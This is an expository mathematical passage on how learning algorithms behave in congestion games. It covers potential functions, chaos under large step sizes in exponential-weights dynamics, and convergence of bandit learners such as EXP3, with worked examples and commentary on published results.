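Their example has two players with three strategies each, and its equilibria form a closed loop inside the four-dimensional space of strategies. If a suitable $V$ existed, with value zero on the loop, the points where $V$ is very small would form a thin tube around the loop, with a hole through the middle. The process would carry the entire strategy space into the tube and keep it there. But the strategy space is solid, and a continuous process can't shrink a solid region onto a ring without tearing it, so no such $V$ exists. The formal proof uses the Conley index, a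 topological quantity that is the same for every region that traps paths leading to the same final set. The whole space and the thin tube have different indices.

The loop exists only because of coincidences in the payoffs, and a game with such coincidences is called degenerate. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for those Milionis and colleagues give a process that works. It moves play straight toward one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total that players could still gain by deviating. The equilibrium must be known in advance, and finding one is believed to be intractable in general.

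Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, distinguish several grades of convergence and note that the theorem rules out only the most demanding. Some processes achieve the weaker grades, even in degenerate games. They conjecture that the real barrier is computational, meaning that no convergent process can have steps that are quick to compute in every game unless all equilibria are also quick to compute.

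Allowing approximate equilibria doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extends the impossibility to approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive volume, up to an error of about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. That version rules out learning processes whose resting behaviour coincides with the whole set of approximate equilibria, which is a strong requirement. None of these theorems covers processes that involve chance.

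### Why a potential makes the difference

Neither result applies to congestion games, because they have a potential. In any game with a potential, the movers' gains sum to zero around a loop of single-player moves, since each gain equals a fall in the potential and the potential ends where it began. In the four-round cycle, player 2 gains 0.5 twice and player 1 loses 0.5 twice, so the total is zero.

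Jordan's game fails this test. Suppose player 3 stays fixed and players 1 and 2 start on the same strategy. Player 1 moves away and gains 1, player 2 follows, player 1 moves away again and gains another 1, and player 2 returns to the start. Player 2's gains cancel because player 3, the only opponent who affects player 2's payoff, does not move, so the total is 2. The game of Milionis and colleagues also has loops in which the gains add up to 2.

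In Jordan's game, player 1 dislikes coinciding with player 2, but player 2 doesn't mind. In a congestion game the harm is mutual, because two players who share a road slow each other by the same amount. One player's payoffs therefore carry information about the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell make this point about two-player potential games, which they list among the families where uncoupled processes do converge. Their impossibility proof depends on being able to change player 3's payoffs while keeping everyone else's fixed, and a game changed in that way generally no longer has a potential.

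The potential also supplies a positive argument. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the expected potential when players use strategies $x$. Rosenthal's identity holds on average too, so the slope of $\Phi$ with respect to player $i$'s strategy is the slope of player $i$'s own expected cost. If every player continuously shifts their strategy in a direction that lowers their own cost, then

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=\sum_i\nabla_{x_i}\Phi\cdot\dot x_i=\sum_i\nabla_{x_i}C_i\cdot\dot x_i\le0.$$

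The players need not know that $\Phi$ exists. The interaction terms that disrupt simultaneous jumps involve products of two players' shifts, so they vanish when the shifts are infinitely small.

$\Phi$ can therefore serve as $V$. When each player lowers their own expected cost as steeply as possible, $\Phi$ strictly decreases until no player can lower their cost any further, which is a Nash equilibrium. $\Phi$ is also constant along any connected set of equilibria, because at an equilibrium all the routes a player mixes over have the same expected cost for that player. Congestion games thus meet the demanding definition that Milionis and colleagues showed cannot be met in general, and an uncoupled process is enough to meet it.

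Biggar and colleagues prove that a process that converges in every game can't have both quick steps and a quickly computable Lyapunov function, unless the complexity classes PPAD and CLS are equal, which most researchers think they are not. Potential games already have such a function, the potential.

For exponential weights the guarantee is slightly weaker. In continuous time the rule becomes the replicator dynamic, under which the probability of action $a$ changes at the rate

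$$\dot x_i(a)=-x_i(a)\,\big[c_i(a)-\bar c_i\big],$$

where $c_i(a)$ is the action's expected cost and $\bar c_i$ is the player's average cost. Substituting this into the formula for $d\Phi/dt$ shows that the potential falls at a rate equal to the sum, over players, of the variance of cost across the actions they mix over. That variance is zero at every Nash equilibrium, but it is also zero when both players take A with certainty, since a player who never tries B has nothing to compare. The replicator dynamic stays there for ever. And two players who start with identical probabilities stay identical and drift to the mixed equilibrium, even though it is a saddle of the potential.

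All this assumes that players adjust continuously. Real learners update once per round by a finite amount, which reintroduces the interaction terms.

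## Step size: how simultaneous correction produces cycles and chaos

Suppose that after every round each learner finds out the expected cost of every action, even those it did not take. Bandit learners know far less, and drawing actions at random adds noise to what they do know. Full information removes both problems, so only the step size $\eta$ can still go wrong. Exponential weights then becomes deterministic. Player $i$ multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{-\eta c_i(a)}$, where $c_i(a)$ is the action's expected cost, and rescales the results to sum to one.

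### Small steps

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{-\eta c}$ is close to $1-\eta c$, and the new probability of action $a$ is

$$x_i(a)\,\frac{1-\eta c_i(a)}{1-\eta\bar c_i}+O(\eta^2)=x_i(a)-\eta\,x_i(a)\big[c_i(a)-\bar c_i\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

Dividing the change by $\eta$ and letting $\eta$ go to zero leaves the replicator equation, along which the expected potential never rises.

The limit throws away the $O(\eta^2)$ term, and the two-route game shows what that term contains. Let the players choose A with probabilities $x$ and $y$. If they change these by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ in the same round, the expected potential changes by exactly

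$$\Delta\Phi=(y-\tfrac12)\,\Delta x+(x-\tfrac12)\,\Delta y+\Delta x\,\Delta y.$$

The first two terms are the savings the players expect. The product $\Delta x\,\Delta y$ is the interaction term that made the jumping players cycle. If both players start from the same probability $x$, each moves by about $-\eta x(1-x)(x-\frac12)$, and the interaction term is then $\eta x(1-x)/2$ times the size of the savings. With $\eta=0.01$ it cancels at most about 0.1% of the savings, but near the mixed equilibrium it cancels all of them when $\eta$ reaches 8.

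In 2009, Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos proved that players who use randomised versions of exponential weights with a small enough step end up, with high probability, at a pure Nash equilibrium in almost every congestion game. The exceptions require special coincidences among the costs.

In the two-route game, the mixed equilibrium is unstable because it is a saddle of the potential. Near it, each round multiplies a deviation that both players share by $1-\eta/4$ and a disagreement between them by $1+\eta/4$, so disagreements grow however small the step is. Chen and Lu point out that convergence to pure equilibria gives a better cost guarantee than low regret alone, because pure equilibria can be a very small part of the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

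### A population on two routes

Instead of two players, Chotibut and colleagues study a very large population of drivers, each too small to affect the traffic. A share $x$ of the total demand $N$ takes route 1, and the routes cost $\alpha Nx$ and $\beta N(1-x)$, with units chosen so that $\alpha+\beta=1$. The two costs are equal at the equilibrium share $b=\beta$, which also minimises total cost. The price of anarchy is therefore exactly 1, and any inefficiency must come from the learning.

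All drivers start with the same probabilities, so the share on route 1 equals each driver's probability of taking it. The cost difference between the routes is $N(x-b)$. Exponential weights multiplies the odds $x/(1-x)$ by $e^{-\eta N(x-b)}$, and the whole system reduces to one line:

$$x\ \longmapsto\ \frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}},\qquad a=\eta N.$$

Doubling the number of drivers has the same effect as doubling everybody's step size. Chotibut and colleagues multiply probabilities by $(1-\epsilon)^{\text{cost}}$, which is the same rule with $\eta=\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$. The map also covers the choice between a congestible road and one with a fixed travel time, the case in *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026). If the costs are $G_1x$ and $G_0$, then $a=\eta G_1$ and $b=G_0/G_1$.

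The slope of the map at $b$ is $1-ab(1-b)$. If the share is off by a small amount $\delta$ today, it is off by $\delta$ times the slope tomorrow. While $ab(1-b)$ is below 1, the share approaches $b$ from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots by less each time, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium is therefore stable up to

$$a=\frac{2}{b(1-b)},$$

which is 8 for an even split and about 22 when nine tenths of the drivers belong on one route. Up to this threshold every starting share strictly between 0 and 1 leads to $b$.

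The product $ab(1-b)$ is the step size times $Nb(1-b)$, each driver's cost at equilibrium. Play near the equilibrium settles if this product is below 2. The same rule holds for any number of parallel routes whose costs are proportional to load.

The table follows the share on route 1 for $b=0.5$, starting from 0.6.

| $a$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
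| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.145 and 0.855 in turn |

With $a=10$, about 85.5 per cent of drivers are on the crowded route every day. The average delay is $(N/2)(0.855^2+0.145^2)\approx0.75(N/2)$, compared with $0.5(N/2)$ at the even split, so it is about 50 per cent higher than necessary.

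### Cycles and chaos

When the two routes are equal ($b=0.5$), play never becomes more complicated than a two-day cycle. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for $a>8$, a single cycle between the shares $\sigma$ and $1-\sigma$ attracts every starting share except a countable set from which play eventually lands exactly on 0.5. As $a$ grows, $\sigma$ goes to zero, so nearly everyone takes the same route each day, alternating between the two. The total cost then approaches twice the optimum, the highest the game allows.

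When the routes are unequal, players can move onto a route and leave it at different speeds. The odds of choosing route 1 can rise in one round by a factor of at most $e^{ab}$ when almost nobody is on it, and fall by a factor of at most $e^{a(1-b)}$ when almost everybody is. These factors are equal only if $b=0.5$. If $b=0.75$, a crowd can move onto route 1 in one round but may need two to leave it.

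For example, a two-player game in Palaiopanos and colleagues has costs of $\ell/4$ and $1.4\ell/4$ at load $\ell$. It reduces to the map with $b=0.75$ and $a=24$, well above the threshold of about 10.7. One of the map's cycles runs through shares of about 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83 before returning to 0.42. Nobody would see this cycle in practice, because each pass multiplies a small deviation by about 11. The cycle still matters because Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous one-dimensional map with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length and is chaotic.

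Their kind of chaos, now called Li–Yorke chaos, means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories come arbitrarily close infinitely often and also move apart again infinitely often. In the example, populations that start with shares of 0.4 and 0.5 are both above 0.99 after one round. After three rounds they are at 0.24 and 0.997.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every $b$ other than 0.5 there is a value of $a$ above which the map has a cycle of length three. Any two-route game with unequal slopes therefore becomes chaotic once demand is high enough, no matter how small the fixed step is. They extend the result to costs that rise as a power of the load and to games with more than two routes, where even identical routes produce chaos at high demand.

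An uncountable set can still have zero length, so Li–Yorke chaos doesn't imply that typical populations behave erratically. In the computations of Chotibut and colleagues, parameter regions where the share never repeats lie next to regions where almost every start leads to a short cycle. For some values, such as $b=0.61$ over a range of $a$, two attracting cycles coexist, and the long-run cost depends on where the population began. Between the stable region and chaos, cycles of length 2, 4, 8 and so on appear in turn. The ratio of successive spacings between these doublings agrees to four digits with Feigenbaum's constant, 4.669, which also appears in many other systems that become chaotic in this way.

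Even when the share wanders for ever, an observer can often predict what fraction of the time it spends in each range. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) applies this idea to the two-route map and finds that the map shows every kind of behaviour possible in one-dimensional systems, including cases where these fractions are predictable.

### What the averages hide

Throughout all this the time-average of the share is exactly $b$, for every $a$ and every start strictly between 0 and 1. The proof takes a few lines. Each round subtracts $a(x_n-b)$ from the logarithm of the odds, so after $T$ rounds

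$$\ln\frac{x_T}{1-x_T}=\ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}-a\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}(x_n-b).$$

The map pushes the share away from 0 and 1, so it never gets arbitrarily close to either. The left-hand side therefore stays within fixed bounds, and so does the sum. Dividing by $T$ shows that the average deviation tends to zero as $T$ grows. For example, the cycle through 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83 averages 0.75.

Both routes then cost the same on average, and a driver who compares long-run averages finds no reason to prefer either. A driver who stayed on one route would nevertheless do better than the population. In a round with share $x$ the average driver pays $N\big[b(1-b)+(x-b)^2\big]$, while either fixed route costs $Nb(1-b)$ in the long run. Regret per round therefore tends to

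$$N\cdot\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{n=1}^{T}(x_n-b)^2,$$

and average total cost divided by the optimum tends to

$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the long-run variance of the share, the limit in the regret formula without the factor $N$. For the cycle in the table the variance is $0.355^2\approx0.126$, which gives the 50 per cent excess.

The price-of-anarchy guarantees for no-regret learners would cap the total cost here at the optimum, but they don't apply because regret does not vanish. The excess cost is zero at the threshold and rises quickly beyond it. With equal routes, setting $a$ one per cent above 8 adds about 3 per cent to the total cost.

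### Two players and two versions of the rule

Palaiopanos and colleagues had found the cycle two years earlier in the two-route game with only two players. Both players use $\eta=10$ and start from the same probability, so their probabilities stay equal and follow the population map with $a=10$ and $b=0.5$. They end up switching together between 0.145 and 0.855.

All the paper's examples depend on identical starts, and it leaves open whether other starts can cycle in larger games. In the two-route game, other starts cannot cycle, whatever the step size. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' probabilities of choosing A, and let $u$ and $v$ be the corresponding log-odds. Each round lowers $u$ by $\eta(y-\frac12)$ and $v$ by $\eta(x-\frac12)$, so the gap $u-v$ grows by $\eta(x-y)$ and never closes once it has opened. The sum $u+v$ stays bounded, so one player's probability of choosing A goes to 1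 and the other's to 0. With $\eta=10$ and starting probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59, the players reach 0.96 and 0.28 after four rounds, and after five they are almost certain to be on different routes.

So the two-player cycle is a curiosity, and a large step makes the players split faster. The population cycle lasts longer. Among $n$ drivers, the gap between any two still grows each round by $\eta$ times the difference in their probabilities, but at the threshold of instability $\eta$ is only about $8/n$. With a thousand drivers, a small gap takes about 350 rounds to double, so the population map can describe the group for hundreds of rounds, though perhaps not indefinitely.

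The main result of Palaiopanos and colleagues concerns a close relative of exponential weights, the linear update, which multiplies each probability by $1-\epsilon c$ instead of $(1-\epsilon)^c$:

$$x_i(a)\ \longmapsto\ x_i(a)\,\frac{1-\epsilon\,c_i(a)}{1-\epsilon\,\bar c_i}.$$

The two rules agree when $\epsilon$ is small, and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. A fixed step is admissible for the linear rule if $1-\epsilon c$ is positive for every cost $c$ the player might face. With any admissible fixed steps, which may differ between players, the expected potential provably falls every round until play reaches a resting point. If the resting points are isolated and every player starts with positive probability on every action, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

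The proof uses an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in 1967. Take a polynomial $Q$ in the players' probabilities with no negative coefficients. Multiply each probability by the slope of $Q$ in that probability, and rescale. Baum and Eagon proved that $Q$ then rises unless nothing has changed, however far the probabilities move. For the two-route game a suitable polynomial is

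$$Q=\Big(\frac1\epsilon-1\Big)(x_A+x_B+y_A+y_B)+\frac12\,(x_Ay_B+x_By_A).$$

Its slope in $x_A$ is $\frac1\epsilon-1+\frac12y_B$, which equals $\frac1\epsilon$ minus the expected cost of A, so the Baum–Eagon step is the linear update. The first bracket always totals 2, so the chance that the players take different routes rises each round. With $\epsilon$ close to 1, two players who start with the same probabilities choose each route with probability almost exactly $\frac12$ after one round, whereas exponential weights with the same $\epsilon$ would make them swing back and forth.

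Palaiopanos and colleagues state the theorem for all congestion games, but it is false in that generality. Take four players and two routes, with a cost of 0.01 for a player alone on a route and 1 for each player who shares one. The theorem allows a step size of $\epsilon=0.99$. If every player chooses A with probability 0.6, the expected costs are about 0.94 for A and 0.79 for B, and the update lowers each player's probability of choosing A to 0.33. The expected potential rises from about 2.17 to 2.23. The next probabilities are 0.77, 0.14 and 0.89, so the swings are widening. The proof requires one polynomial that reproduces every player's costs, which can be constructed only if all players have the same cost in each outcome. They do in the two-player version of this game, but not in the four-player version when one player is alone and three share.

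Independent work supports this for milder costs. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three rules for large populations that all have the replicator equation as their small-step limit. In two-strategy congestion games with linear payoffs, the linear rule converges for every step size. Exponential weights becomes unstable at a large enough step for every equilibrium split, and chaotic for almost every one. Under the third rule, people copy others who are doing better, and the outcome depends on where the equilibrium lies. Some equilibria attract play at every step size, while for others play can become chaotic. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) also proves chaos for populations that switch strategies by comparing payoffs. None of these differences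 appear in the replicator equation, because they all come from the term that the limit discards.

### Shrinking steps, mixed populations and forgetting

The standard remedy is to shrink the step size over time. If $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in round $n$ and demand is constant, $a$ eventually falls below any threshold. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves that exponential weights then reaches equilibrium in games with large populations, provided that the ratio of the sum of squared step sizes to the sum of step sizes tends to zero, as it does for steps of $1/\sqrt n$.

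Chotibut and colleagues answer that demand may grow as well. Since only the product of step size and demand matters, demand that grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ keeps the system chaotic forever. They call this growth slow, but it multiplies the original demand by ten after 100 rounds and by a hundred after 10,000. Demand for a road is unlikely to grow that much, although demand for a popular online service might.

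Adaptive step sizes don't remove the problem either. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) proves that chaos still occurs in large populations when the step size can vary continuously with the state of play, for instance when drivers take larger steps if the routes look alike.

Drivers also differ from one another. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, give each type of driver its own starting probability and its own value $a_i$ of the parameter $a$. All types respond to the same cost difference, so their log-odds change in proportion to $a_i$, and one number still describes the state of the whole system. At equilibrium, the map that updates this number has slope 1 minus the population average of $a_ix_i(1-x_i)$. Because $x(1-x)$ never exceeds one quarter,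 play converges whenever every $a_i$ is below 8. If $b$ is not one half and every $a_i$ is large enough, play is again chaotic, though both routes still cost the same on average.

In the convergent case, Bielawski and colleagues find many equilibria instead of one, because only the average share has to equal $b$. Differences in early beliefs therefore persist indefinitely. In their example, $b=0.3$, half the drivers have learning rate 1 and start at 0.2, and the other half have learning rate 3 and start at 0.6. Solving their equation gives about 0.17 for the slow half and 0.43 for the fast half.

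Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, study learners who average their past regrets instead of adding them up, so the starting point matters less over time. They prove that in continuous time the learners in such a population become alike. In games with a potential, the population approaches quantal response equilibria, in which better actions are more likely but no action is certain. However, continuous time rules out overshooting, so the result does not apply to large steps.

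A learner might instead forget old data at a steady rate. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, multiply the log-odds by $1-\sigma$ before each update, where $\sigma$ runs from 0 (perfect memory) to 1 (only the last round counts). Forgetting has three effects:

- The resting point $\bar x$ moves from $b$ towards one half. With $b=0.4$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $a=5$, play rests at about 0.43.
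- Instability sets in sooner. The slope at the resting point is $1-\sigma-a\bar x(1-\bar x)$, so for equal routes the threshold falls from 8 to $8-4\sigma$.
- Chaos becomes rarer. At large $a$ almost every start leads to a cycle of length two if $b$ lies between $\frac{1-\sigma}{2-\sigma}$ and $\frac{1}{2-\sigma}$, and the system is chaotic if $b$ lies outside that range.

With $\sigma=0.5$ the range is one third to two thirds. A predictable swing between two crowded roads can cause as much delay as an unpredictable one, though a designer who wants predictable traffic might still prefer it.

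The newest variant, from *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026), adds occasional accidents on route 1. Drivers share a belief $q$ about how likely an accident is, and add $cq$ to the normalised cost difference $x-b$. Each round, $q$ moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards a risk signal $p_0+p_1x$, which increases with traffic. The resting share is then $(b-cp_0)/(1+cp_1)$. If $c=100$ and $p_0=p_1=0.001$, a route that would otherwise carry half the drivers carries 36 per cent.

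When both the share and the belief move, new behaviour appears in the computations. The two can follow a closed loop without ever repeating exactly. The equilibrium can also be stable while a cycle or a chaotic pattern attracts other starting points, so a large enough shock could knock a settled population out of equilibrium. This cannot happen in the plain two-route map, where a stable equilibrium attracts every starting point. Even when both quantities move, the time-average still converges to the equilibrium.

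### How large real steps are

Whether this instability matters in practice depends on how strongly learners react. Suppose two equal roads each take 30 minutes when drivers split evenly, all of it due to congestion. Step size times equilibrium cost must stay below 2 for play to be stable, so the step size must stay below $1/15$ per minute. At that limit, a driver who finds the other road 10 minutes faster today multiplies the odds of taking it tomorrow by $e^{10/15}$, or about 1.9. Play therefore becomes unstable once a 10-minute difference leads all drivers to roughly double their odds of switching each day, which is not an extreme reaction.

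Drivers who never reconsider add zero to the average in the mixed-population formula. If half the population never reconsiders and is split evenly between the two roads, the other half can react twice as strongly, nearly quadrupling its odds, before the equilibrium loses stability. Habit may do more to stabilize traffic than any careful choice of step size.

In their work on forgetting, Bielawski and colleagues cite laboratory estimates of how sharply people respond to payoffs. These estimates are often large, sometimes in double digits, but they aren't directly comparable with a threshold of 8. The estimates depend on the units of payoff in each experiment, and the threshold depends on the cost that a whole population creates.

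For software, whether a step is too large depends on the scale of the costs. Theorists usually rescale costs to lie between 0 and 1, and in those units the threshold for two equal routes with linear costs is a step of 4, far above the steps that regret bounds recommend. Chotibut and colleagues object that rescaling hides the difficulty, because regret is then measured as a fraction of the worst possible traffic jam. In the example, the worst case is 60 minutes, with everyone on one road, and the standard bound guarantees regret below one minute per day only after about 2,600 days, or seven years. They also argue that in a very large population, steps small enough to be safe produce almost no learning.

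That waiting time comes from a worst-case bound, though, and this game settles much faster. With a step of $1/60$ per minute, the distance from an even split roughly halves every day. Drivers need to know the 60 at least roughly, but it changes with the number of other drivers, which they cannot see. A wrong guess does more harm when costs rise more steeply. Piliouras and colleagues find that when each route's cost is the $p$-th power of its load, the step must shrink in proportion to $N^p$ to stay below the threshold. If costs rise with the fourth power, a learner tuned for half the actual traffic takes steps sixteen times too large.

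## Feedback: learning from one's own results alone

The drivers in the previous section learned the expected cost of both routes after every round. Bandit learners have to estimate the cost of the route they did not take. Their estimates are noisy, and the noise differs from driver to driver. This noise makes it harder for a single learner to commit to a route, but it also keeps players from repeatedly making the same move at the same time.

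### What a player sees after a round

Suppose each player in the two-route game picks a route by tossing a fair coin, and both pick A. The table shows what player 1 learns under four kinds of feedback, from most to least informative.

| Feedback | What player 1 learns | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of every route | A 0.75, B 0.75 | a player who knows the game and the other's probabilities |
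| Realised cost of every route (full feedback) | A 1, B 0.5 | a driver with a navigation app |
| Cost and load of each resource used (semi-bandit feedback) | A 1, two users | a computer that can count the traffic on its own links |
| Total cost of the action taken (bandit feedback) | 1 | a commuter with a watch |

Chen and Lu (2015), in *Playing Congestion Games with Bandit Feedbacks*, point out that almost all convergence results for congestion games had relied on one of the richer kinds of feedback, in which either the players knew the cost functions or a public bulletin board posted the cost of every path after each round. The term "semi-bandit" can mislead, because Heliou and colleagues use it for a noisy version of the table's second row, in which players also get an estimate for the actions they did not take.

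In this small game, the bandit learner is handicapped by not knowing the cost table. A player who knew it could deduce from a cost of 1 that the other player was also on A, and therefore that B would have cost 0.5. Michou and colleagues similarly observe that their players need to see the loads only if they don't know how each resource's cost depends on load.

### Estimating the cost of the road not taken

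Let $p(a)$ be the probability with which a player takes action $a$ this round, and let $c(a)$ be the cost that $a$ has, or would have had, given what the others did. EXP3 estimates this cost by

$$\hat c(a)=\begin{cases}c(a)/p(a) & \text{if the player took } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the player draws its action independently of the others, the estimate has expected value $p(a)\cdot c(a)/p(a)+(1-p(a))\cdot 0=c(a)$ for any given choices by them. Averaging over those choices as well gives the expected cost of $a$ against the others' current strategies. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every action with positive probability, however small.

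The price is variance. Squaring the estimate before averaging leaves one factor of $1/p(a)$ uncancelled, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E[c(a)^2]}{p(a)}-\big(\mathbb E[c(a)]\big)^2.$$

If the other player picks a route by tossing a fair coin, route A costs 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its mean cost is 0.75 and its mean squared cost is 0.625.

| Probability of taking A | Variance of the estimate | Standard deviation |
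|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 62 | 7.9 |
| 0.001 | 624 | 25 |

With full feedback, the standard deviation would be 0.25 in every row. A player who takes A once in a thousand rounds needs about 62,000 rounds to reduce the standard error of its average estimate to 0.1.

Semi-bandit feedback helps when routes share roads, because the player can divide each road's cost by the probability of using that road. For example, a trip with ten successive choices between two roads has 1,024 possible routes. A player that picks routes uniformly at random multiplies the total cost by 1,024 if it sees only the total, but multiplies each road's cost by 2 if it sees the costs separately.

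Adding the same constant to every cost has no effect under full feedback, because exponential weights respond only to cost differences. Under bandit feedback, it changes the noise in the learner's cost estimates, because the learner divides the constant by $p(a)$ too.

Suppose player 2 always plays B, and player 1 runs plain EXP3 with a fixed step of 0.1 and currently plays A 99 per cent of the time. Each round on A adds about 0.05 to A's step-scaled total of estimated costs and nothing to B's, so the odds of playing B rise by about 5 per cent a round. When player 1 finally plays B, it adds $0.1\times1/0.01=10$ to B's total, and the odds of B fall by a factor of 22,000. They take about two hundred rounds on A to recover. On average the updates favour A, but the probability of B cannot tend to zero, because after each collapse it climbs again, usually to about half the step size, before the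 next draw of B. The update rule alone therefore implies that plain EXP3 with a fixed step and costs bounded above zero never settles on a pure equilibrium, even against an opponent whose action is fixed.

The opposite happens if each player in the same game instead maximises a reward of 1.5 minus its cost. Each round on A then raises A's score, whatever reward B would have given. Two players who start at 50–50 with a step of 0.5 have slightly more than a 1 per cent chance of both choosing the same route in the first round and in every later round, leaving the other route empty. Uniform exploration prevents this lock-in, and shrinking steps remove the sawtooth in the cost version.

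### Convergence in potential games

Heliou and colleagues combined the two remedies. Their players run EXP3 with uniform exploration, as in Auer and colleagues' original version, but the step size $\eta_n$ and exploration rate $\varepsilon_n$ change with the round $n$. They proved last-iterate convergence from bandit feedback alone. In a generic potential game, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if the step size is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, with $\frac12 < \beta \le 1$, and the exploration rate falls to zero at a suitable speed.

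"Suitably" stands for three conditions:

- $\eta_n/\varepsilon_n^2\to0$, which makes the square of any single jump in the totals negligible next to $\eta_n$.
- $\sum_n\eta_n^2/\varepsilon_n<\infty$, which bounds the total variance of the noise.
- $(\varepsilon_n-\varepsilon_{n+1})/\eta_n^2\to0$, which stops the exploration rate from falling too abruptly.

As printed, the last two conditions contradict each other. If $\varepsilon_n=n^{-q}$, the second requires $q<2\beta-1$ and the third requires $q>2\beta-1$, and no other vanishing schedule satisfies both. Most likely, the $\eta_n^2$ in the third condition is a misprint for $\eta_n$. With that correction, the third condition holds for every schedule of this form, and the others require $q<\beta/2$ and $q<2\beta-1$. Step sizes of $n^{-0.8}$ with exploration rates of $n^{-0.3}$ meet both requirements. Under that schedule, a player still explores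 in 6 per cent of rounds after 10,000 rounds and in 1.6 per cent after a million.

The proof uses stochastic approximation, a method for showing that a noisy process with shrinking steps ends up following a differential equation.

1. Split each update into signal and noise. Adding $\eta_n\hat c(a)$ is the same as adding $\eta_n$ times the true expected cost, plus $\eta_n$ times an error that averages zero. Without the error, each round would be a small step along the replicator equation.
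2. Measure time by the sum of the steps so far, and look at a window of fixed length on that clock. The noise that accumulates within it has a variance of at most a constant times the sum of $\eta_k^2/\varepsilon_k$ over the window. The whole series converges, so this goes to zero for later and later windows.
3. Conclude that play shadows a solution of the replicator equation ever more closely over any such window. The mathematician Michel Benaïm had built this theory for errors of bounded variance. The variance here grows as $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks, so Heliou and colleagues extended it with Burkholder's inequality, a bound on sums of errors that average zero.
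4. Use the potential. The replicator equation lowers the expected potential everywhere except at rest points, and Benaïm's theory then implies that play approaches a connected set of rest points. A generic game has finitely many, so play converges to a single one.
5. Rule out rest points that aren't equilibria. Both players on A is a rest point. If play converged to it, B would be cheaper by nearly 0.5 in every late round, so the log-odds of B would rise by about $0.5\,\eta_n$ per round on average. The steps sum to infinity, so the log-odds would too, and play would leave.

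Some ordinary congestion games are not generic. A game is generic if small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. The two-route game loses this property if a third player joins and costs are still half the load. If player 1 is on A and player 2 is on B, player 3 has a cost of 1 on either route, so every mixture by player 3 gives an equilibrium. Step 4 then fails because the rest points form a continuum. Identical servers are common, though real roads are never exactly identical.

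If the exploration rate stays at a constant $\varepsilon$, the variance stays bounded and any $\beta$ in $(0,1]$ works, but the guarantee weakens to an approximate equilibrium whose error vanishes with $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the two-route game, players who have settled on different routes each take their own route 95 per cent of the time, and each could save 0.0225 per round by never leaving it.

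Chen and Lu avoid the variance problem by dividing time into episodes. Each player keeps one mixed strategy throughout an episode, gathers cost statistics, and updates only at the end. Chen and Lu prove that a potential quickly falls close to its minimum and stays there. However, the scheme requires some coordination, because everyone's episodes must coincide. The potential also depends only on expected loads. With two players, it has the same value when they take separate routes as when each chooses a route by tossing a coin, so it cannot distinguish the pure equilibria from the mixed one. This distinction matters much less with thousands of players, since each of them barely affects the load.

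### The saddle at 50–50

The theorem of Heliou and colleagues allows the limit to be a mixed equilibrium. In the two-route game, each player would then take each route with probability $\frac12$, which is a saddle point of the expected potential. The potential rises from $1.25$ to $1.25+s^2$ if both players take A with probability $\frac12+s$, and falls to $1.25-s^2$ if one takes A with probability $\frac12+s$ and the other with probability $\frac12-s$.

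Identical deterministic learners with small steps drift to this point and stay, but independent bandit learners move apart. Suppose both are at 50–50 and choose separate routes. Each then adds $\eta$ to the step-scaled total of its own route, so the gap between their log-odds changes by $2\eta$. This happens in half of all rounds, and the slope of the potential then widens the gap, multiplying it by about $1+\eta/4$ per round. A rough calculation that treats the noise as constant gives about 900 rounds with $\eta=0.01$, and about 50 with $\eta=0.1$, before the players' probabilities of choosing a given route are typically around 73 and 27 per cent.

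The saddle's curvatures become more unequal as the number of players grows. For $n$ players and a resource whose cost rises by $\beta_e$ per user, Michou and colleagues compute a curvature of $(n-1)\beta_e$ in the direction where all players move together and $-\beta_e$ in each of the $n-1$ directions where they diverge. The share of players using the resource therefore returns to balance $n-1$ times as fast as individual players diverge. When costs are linear, the extra term that Michou and colleagues use to draw players towards the average strategy has to be stronger than $\beta_e$. Players estimate that average from the loads they see, dividing by $p$ as above.

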